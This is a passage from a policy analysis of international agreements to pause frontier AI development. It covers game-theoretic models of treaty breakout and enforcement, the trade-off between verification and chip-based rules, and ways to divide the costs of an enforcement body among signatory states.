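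Governments may not see their own projects as so dangerous. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system and a 20% risk that China will build one if the United States does not. A government concerned only with its own survival would then go ahead with its project. They argue that an agreement covering both countries removes the reason to fear the other's project. This works only if the United States also believes that winning would be worse than mutual restraint.

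Under Gan's payoffs, breakout is worth less than cooperation only if the chance of catastrophe when one government advances alone is above 34%. Gan assumes it is 20%. The danger of a race between two governments does not affect this comparison, because a government that breaks out successfully avoids the race. The argument for light enforcement therefore depends on how dangerous governments think it would be to advance alone.

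Enforcement becomes harder if only the two-sided race is very dangerous. The threat to restart is credible only if a government that discovers a breakout would rather race than wait. With Gan's payoffs, it would no longer prefer racing once the chance of catastrophe in a race is above 53%. No amount of monitoring can then deter cheating, because the cheat knows that nobody will respond. The same problem arises with the risks from Gan's simulation, in which a race that starts at the beginning of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

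Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to detect, because it would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They concede that detection could become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power, and the Oxford report assumes that both may happen.

### Whether verification leaves a sudden breakout possible

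An agreement that only verifies compliance lets its members keep all their chips. Aarne and Petrie call this a compute overhang, because a member that leaves can immediately use those chips for whatever the agreement banned. Others would follow, and the resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement prevented. Aarne and Petrie's alternative is to build the rules into the chips, so that the chips would not run banned work unless most or all of the members approved a change to the rules.

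Despite this danger, Aarne and Petrie think an accord based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on built-in rules. If one state openly breaks a verification agreement, the others can respond at once because their own chips are unrestricted. If a state secretly finds a way around built-in rules, its rivals remain bound while it pulls ahead. Built-in rules would be safer if a few hours of cheating were enough to win, but Aarne and Petrie do not find that plausible at present.

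They test the stability of agreements with a simple model. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the side that cheats first otherwise wins with probability p, both sides comply as long as

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning the race, given that no catastrophe occurs. Aarne and Petrie think verification could be fast enough to keep a cheater's chance below 74%.

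One of their general conclusions does not follow from this condition. They state that cooperation is stable, however large the cheat's advantage, if d is above 1/W, but the correct threshold is 1 − 1/W. The risk of catastrophe therefore has to exceed 33% when W is 1.5 and 67% when W is 3, rather than 67% and 33%. The mistake makes agreements look less stable than they are when winning is worth less than twice as much as cooperation, and more stable than they are when it is worth more.

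In the same model, a race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675 to each side if both are equally likely to win. An agreement is worth 1 before verification costs, so each side would accept costs of up to 0.325 to avoid a race. A side with a 65% chance of winning would accept only 0.12, and one with a 75% chance would not join even if verification were free. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to persuade such a leader to join.

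These results depend on the assumption that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which the paper acknowledges is probably false. If losing is less bad, racing is worth more to governments, and they will pay less to avoid it.

### How far the environmental model carries over

In both environmental and AI agreements, deterring a cheat requires an expected penalty at least equal to the gain from cheating. In Gan's example, the chance of discovery is 32%, and the cheat loses 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2 if the other side responds in time. The expected penalty is therefore 0.32 × 2.2, or about 0.7, which is what a successful breakout gains over cooperation. Members of an environmental agreement can set a heavier fine and spend less on inspections, but AI rivals can threaten only to restart the race, and they cannot choose how large that penalty is.

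A deposit that a government forfeits if it cheats would add to the penalty, but it would have to be enormous. In Gan's example, increasing the penalty by half would require a deposit worth 1.1 to the government that pays it, which is more than national survival is worth apart from strategic control. Ordinary fines would do almost nothing to deter a government that expected a secret advance to give it lasting control.

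Timing matters much more for AI agreements than for environmental ones. An environmental enforcer can discover a breach a year later and still fine the offender, and one extra year of pollution does limited damage. An AI breach may be discovered only after the cheat has a decisive lead. The environmental fee, x = (c − b)/(αf), also stays the same each year, whereas the monitoring in Gan's example has to more than double within 24 months. Even a short interruption in funding could be dangerous. If monitoring stopped for the first three months of a secret advance at the start of the pause, the chance of discovering it in time would fall from 32% to 25%, too low to deter it.

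The finding that costly enforcement can increase membership is the least likely to carry over to AI agreements, because it does not apply to a pact between the only two capable states. The finding that higher enforcement costs make fewer agreements possible still applies.

A third capable state would change the problem, though perhaps not as the environmental model predicts. A partial agreement to cut pollution can still be worth having, because an outsider that keeps polluting does not undo the members' cuts. But an outsider that kept developing frontier AI during a pause could overtake every member, so members might refuse to pause until all capable states had joined, however little verification cost.

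## Ways to share the bill among signatories to a frontier AI accord

Proposals for international AI bodies often don't specify who would fund them, and the few that do differ. Under one draft treaty, the United States and China would pay the whole regular budget, while a closely related draft would have every member pay a share.

### Proposed budgets and funding clauses

In 2024 Justin Curl, then a law student at Harvard, compared 20 international bodies. He expects an organisation that enforces AI standards to cost between $50 million and $500 million a year. He based the range on the budgets of existing organisations, not on how many inspectors or data centres an accord would involve. The OPCW's budget is near the lower end of the range and the IAEA's is near the upper end.

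Curl thinks political will is scarcer than money. The supply chain for AI hardware is concentrated in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. These countries can already set standards and export controls with a few allies, so they have little reason to hand that power to an international body.

He proposes five principles for funding one:

- A member's contribution should depend on something related to what it gains from the organisation.
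- Members that cannot pay should get some flexibility, but the organisation should be able to penalise non-payment.
- The organisation should be able to do its core work without any voluntary contributions.
- It should have formal rules for money that donors earmark for particular purposes.
- It should earn some income of its own.

Curl cites two organizations as models for tying contributions to gains. The International Maritime Organization charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization charges them by their share of trade. He suggests penalties for non-payment, including cutting off access to model evaluations or computing resources, but the United States and China could do without that access.

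He bases his warning about voluntary money on the World Health Organization, which gets more than 75% of its budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers thought it was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. Compulsory dues only partly solve the problem, since the largest payers have been late in paying their dues to the IAEA and the OPCW.

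Audit fees could give the organisation its own income. Curl counts 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems) and assumes each would pay about $200,000 a year for audits. These fees would raise $9 million a year, which he rounds up to $10 million. The $9 million would cover 18% of the organisation's cost at the low end of his range and 2% at the high end. To pay the whole bill, each company would have to contribute between $1.1 million and $11.1 million a year. The lower figure is not outlandish, since listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million a year complying with one American law on financial reporting.

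Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under Article III, the members of an Executive Council would pay the regular budget and decide how to divide it. The council would start with the United States and China, and those two may remain its only members, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Other states could join the agreement without contributing to the regular budget.

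*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has many of the same articles but a different funding rule. All parties pay dues on a scale derived from the UN's, with a minimum and a maximum, and a conference adopts the budget, with one vote per party. Voluntary contributions go to safety research and to helping members build expertise, so compulsory dues would fund inspections, as Curl recommends.

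At current UN rates, the United States would pay $110 million of a $500 million budget, China $100 million and all other states together $290 million. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would pay $250 million each if they split the cost equally.

The World AI Cooperation Organization does not yet offer a model for sharing costs. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), RCC, a regional body for communications authorities, summarises the organisation's functions without mentioning funding. The Chinese government describes the organisation as committed to "extensive consultation and joint contribution", but this diplomatic phrase does not set a scale of dues. Any scale would have to suit poor members as well as rich ones, since Togo and Sudan were among five states that signed the founding agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's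 *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a campaign group, has a much larger plan. In 2024 it estimated that a treaty organisation and a public AI laboratory would together cost over $15 billion. Sovereign funds and private investors would finance the laboratory. In *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, the group also expects the laboratory to earn money by licensing technology, selling services and issuing certificates of compliance. The laboratory would then be certifying its own customers and competitors, which would make its certificates hard to trust.

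### Three states and a bill of 12

Whether an accord survives can depend on the rule for sharing its costs. Suppose three states, A, B and C, have surpluses of 10, 6 and 1. The enforcer costs 12 a year, and the accord would collapse if any state left. Each state stays only if it pays no more than its surplus.

| How the states divide the bill | A pays | B pays | C pays | Who leaves | Largest bill that keeps all three |
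|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | C | 3 |
| National income (50%, 40%, 10%) | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | C | 10 |
| Computing capacity (60%, 38%, 2%) | 7.2 | 4.56 | 0.24 | nobody | 15.8 |
| A and B pay everything, in proportion to surplus | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0 | nobody | 16 |
| All three pay in proportion to surplus | 7.1 | 4.2 | 0.7 | nobody | 17 |

Under equal shares, C would pay four times its surplus. Under income shares, C would pay only 0.2 more than its surplus, but that is enough to end an accord that would have left the three states with a combined gain of 5. A and B would do better to pay the extra 0.2 themselves. An imperfect formula can therefore work if members are willing to make exceptions, as the IAEA did when it reduced poorer members' payments for safeguards.

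If the bill exceeds 17, the three states together cannot pay it under any rule. If it is between 15.8 and 17, all three could stay, but not under the computing rule. At a bill of 16, for example, that rule would charge B 6.08, slightly more than its surplus.

The computing rule does well in this example because the state with the most computing capacity also gains the most from the accord. But a state far ahead in AI may expect to win a race, in which case it has less to gain from restraint. Suppose that A's surplus is 6 and B's is 10. The total is still 17, but the computing rule charges A 7.2, which is more than its surplus, so A leaves. Income shares with a discount for C would keep all three states in the accord, with payments of 6, 5 and 1.

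Computing capacity is a doubtful measure of how much a signatory gains from the accord. Merchant tonnage roughly reflects how much a country uses the sea, but a state without AI chips may benefit as much from a halt to dangerous AI as a state with millions of them. Capacity is a better measure of how much there is to inspect.

If each signatory pays for inspections of its own facilities, C leaves if its facilities account for more than 8.3% of the cost, and B leaves if its facilities account for more than half. Many small sites can take longer to inspect than one large one, so a minor AI power could pay more than its share of the world's chips would suggest.

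Fees on companies can make the income rule workable. If companies paid 2 of the 12, C's share of the remaining 10 would be 1, which equals its surplus. The fees reduce profits and tax revenue in the states where the companies are based, but A and B could absorb these losses in this case, even if all the companies were in B.

### How the six rules affect the enforcer

The rules also differ in how much they expose the enforcer to pressure and in whether they give anyone a reason to hide facilities.

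| Rule | Independence of the enforcer | Temptation to hide facilities | What happens if the largest payer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Good with many members, poor with two | None from the dues | The loss is small unless there are few members |
| National income | Depends on the highest rate | None from the dues | At UN rates, the enforcer loses 22% of its budget |
| Computing capacity | Poor if two states own most AI chips | Slight | The enforcer may lose more than half its budget |
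| Payment by the inspected party | Poor if that party can delay payment or choose the inspector | Strong | Inspections stop where there is most to inspect |
| Fees on AI companies | Poor if a few companies pay most of the fees | Strong for small companies | The home government can make the company pay, if it wants to |
| Refundable deposits | Good if no member controls the money | None if the amount is fixed | The enforcer can use the deposit until it runs out |

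### Charging for what inspectors need to find

If dues depend on computing capacity, each chip a state declares adds to its bill, but only slightly. The MIRI draft prices 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so a cluster of 100,000 would cost roughly $3.1 billion. If this cluster made up 1% of members' computing capacity, it would add about $5 million to its owner's share of a $500 million annual bill, or 0.16% of what the chips cost. A government that hid the cluster would be far more likely to be doing so for banned work than to save on dues.

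Governments are more likely to argue about what to count than to hide anything outright. An American company's data centre in another country could count towards either state's share. Shipping has the same problem, because many owners register their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, whose dues then rise. Governments would also argue about military computers. The MIRI draft would make measurement easier by requiring members to register all clusters larger than 16 H100s, list the type and number of chips, and update the register every 90 days. Inspectors could check the register against chip makers' sales records.

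Charging owners directly for inspections gives them a stronger reason to hide their chips, especially if they own few. A fee of $200,000 would be trivial for the owner of 100,000 chips but would equal 40% of the value of a 16-chip cluster. A company slightly above that size could avoid the fee by splitting its chips between two buildings. Fees that rise with the number of chips would avoid this problem. Charging large owners per site could be useful, because it would encourage them to keep their chips in fewer places, which the draft also requires.

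The draft suggests paying owners of small clusters to disclose them. Governments could buy their chips, subsidise their electricity if they move the chips to a monitored facility, and buy broken chips so that inspectors can certify their destruction. This makes disclosure profitable but can be expensive. Buying 1,000 clusters at $500,000 each would cost $500 million, as much as Curl's most expensive enforcer costs in a year. The government where the chips are located would pay, so the cost would not appear in the enforcer's budget.

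In a challenge inspection, one member asks for a search of a suspicious site in another. The draft allows up to 20 a year in each country but does not specify who pays. If the inspected state paid, a rival could run up its costs with unfounded requests, and if the requesting state paid, poor members could not afford to ask. Paying from the common budget avoids both problems.

### Fees that shrink when the accord works

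Under Curl's scheme, member states would pass laws requiring leading AI companies to let the international body audit them. The body would set the fee, and the company could not choose a more lenient auditor. By contrast, each company in the White House accord hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please its client.

Fees are still an unreliable way to fund an accord that aims to stop frontier development. The MIRI draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. If companies obeyed the ban, they would have no frontier training runs to audit, and income from those audits would disappear just as the enforcer needed money to look for secret runs. A fee on chips or data centres would last longer, because the draft lets owners keep using chips to run existing models.

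Fees also raise no money from secret government projects, because a ministry that trains a banned system in its own data centre will not ask for an audit. The enforcer would rely on governments to collect the fees from their companies, so a state could withhold payment by not collecting them.

### Deposits as security for the dues

Only the interest on a refundable deposit can pay for inspections, because the enforcer has to give the deposit back. At an assumed interest rate of 4%, members would have to deposit between $1.25 billion and $12.5 billion to pay for an enforcer in Curl's cost range.

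A deposit could be much smaller if it guaranteed the dues instead of deterring a secret breakout. Each member could deposit one year's contribution when it joined, and the enforcer could draw on it whenever the member paid late. At UN rates and an annual budget of $500 million, the United States would deposit $110 million. A body outside the members' control would have to hold the money, since a government could freeze a deposit held in its own banks.

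The MIRI researchers mention that members could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. This would work much like a deposit of chips. It would deter withdrawal better than a cash deposit of the same value, because a state that lost it would also lose part of what it needed to build the banned system. But it would also make the owner vulnerable to the host country. The draft leaves this option out of its main text, along with switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

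### Why two powers might pay most of the bill

If the United States and China are the only states able to build frontier systems, the accord would collapse if either left but would probably survive a smaller state's departure. Even a modest bill might drive a smaller state out, so the simplest way to keep everyone in is to charge mainly the two powers.

Technology companies could also afford to pay for the enforcer. Curl notes that they were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI data centres in 2024. Even the most expensive enforcer in his range would cost $500 million, or 0.5% of $100 billion.

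The two powers would still have to agree on how to divide the bill. In the three-state example, if C pays nothing, both stay in the accord as long as A pays between 6 and 10 and B pays the rest, but they would argue over who pays the 4 units between those limits. An equal split of 6 each would leave B with no gain, though it might look natural to two rivals that want to be treated as equals.

Other states may matter more to an agreement than the size of their AI industries suggests. On the forum LessWrong, researchers at MIRI argue that an agreement can work without every country joining if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. In that case, some supplier countries would be essential too. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, make equipment that chip factories need, though they might own few AI chips. They would then pay little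 under a rule based on computing power, which may be appropriate, because limits on chip production would cost their companies sales. They might even need compensation to stay in the agreement.

### What the largest payers would control

Under the MIRI draft, the members that fund the budget also adopt it, appoint the head of the technical body and can veto that body's decisions. They must agree unanimously to any challenge inspection, so the United States and China could each block a search of their own sites.

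The draft makes up for this by letting each power check the other. Both verify compliance through their own intelligence agencies, and the technical body must give them all the information it has. If one power blocks an inspection, the other can draw its own conclusions and respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force. The council reviews the use of force only afterwards. The technical body therefore acts more as a shared service for two rivals than as an independent enforcer.

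A great power's influence would come mainly from its veto and its importance to the accord, so charging it less would not make it much weaker. Giving it a large share of the bill would also let it disrupt the enforcer by paying late. Under the draft, a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and either remove its large chip clusters from its territory or disable them, but a state that only pays late faces neither requirement.

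In the three-state example, A pays 7.2 under the computing rule. If A stopped paying but continued to restrain itself, B and C could together add at most 2.2, less than a third of the missing money, before they would do better by leaving. If A withheld its payment to protest an inspection, B and C would have to give in, find other money or let the enforcer cut its work.

A reserve equal to one year of A's payments would give the members a year to respond if A stopped paying. To save that amount, 7.2, over five years, they would need to raise the annual bill from 12 to 13.44. Under the computing rule, they would then pay 8.06, 5.11 and 0.27, which all three can afford. An advantage is that A would have supplied 60% of the reserve, and so would have paid in advance for part of its own default.

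Members could also cap the largest share. For voluntary contributions, Curl recommends rules suggested by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, including a minimum number of donors for each project and a limit on how much of a programme any one donor may fund. Compulsory dues could have a similar limit, but a low cap can break up the accord. In the example, B and C can pay at most 7 together, so A has to pay at least 5, or 42% of the bill. A cap of 22%, the UN's highest rate, would leave part of that bill unpaid. A low cap works only if many other members value the accord enough to pay the rest.

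### What broad contributions would add

Spreading the bill widely protects the enforcer better than the three-state example suggests, because a real accord could have far more members. If the United States and China split the budget equally, the enforcer would lose half of it when either stopped paying. At UN rates, it would lose 22% if the United States stopped. If both stopped, it would still have 58% of its budget, compared with nothing under the two-power split. The OPCW's troubles show that losing most of a 22% contribution is serious, but that an inspectorate can survive it for a while.

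Members that pay also have a stronger claim to a say in how the enforcer works. If the two powers paid for everything, other governments might see the enforcer's inspectors as agents of Washington and Beijing and be less willing to let them in. Curl considers poorer countries' participation essential to an AI organisation's legitimacy. He suggests separating votes from payments, as CERN does by giving each member one vote regardless of how much it contributes.

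Under the *Tentative Draft*, members have equal votes on the size of the budget, so the United States and China would have only two votes between them while owing 42% of it at UN rates. If other members regularly outvoted them, the two countries would have a reason to pay late. Requiring approval from a majority of members who together pay more than half the budget would protect both groups, but it would make the budget harder to increase.

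A state that cannot build frontier AI can free ride on an accord between the United States and China, so it will pay only for something it would lose by staying out. Both drafts offer such a benefit by allowing only parties to own or operate large clusters of AI chips. If access to such chips were worth 3 to C in the example, its surplus would rise from 1 to 4, and it could afford even an equal share of the bill. But suppliers would have to refuse to sell chips to outsiders, who might see this as coercion.

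Help with using AI safely could have the same effect without the threat. The UN Secretary-General's July 2025 report on AI finance sets out ways to fund such help through voluntary contributions. If that money were kept separate from the inspection budget, a fall in donations would not stop inspections.

Some states could contribute in kind. Countries that make chips or chip-making equipment could supply sales records, which help inspectors find undeclared clusters. Others could provide inspectors, laboratories or a site for the shared data centre where rivals check each other's records. A neutral host might be more useful to the accord than its cash contribution suggests, though the enforcer would then depend on that host.

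States that prefer to stay outside the accord could still help pay for it as supporters. If the bill in the three-state example rose to 18, an outside state that gained 3 from the accord could cover the shortfall of 1, on condition that all three members paid their own shares.

Supporters and smaller members would probably want to see the results of the inspections they helped pay for. The MIRI draft guarantees full access only to the United States and China. Other members receive what the technical body chooses to share, and outsiders have no right to any information. Regular reports to all contributors would make it easier to raise money, but would also give more governments sensitive information about data centres. A summary of which sites inspectors had visited and whether they had found a breach would reveal less, and might be enough to persuade a government to keep paying.
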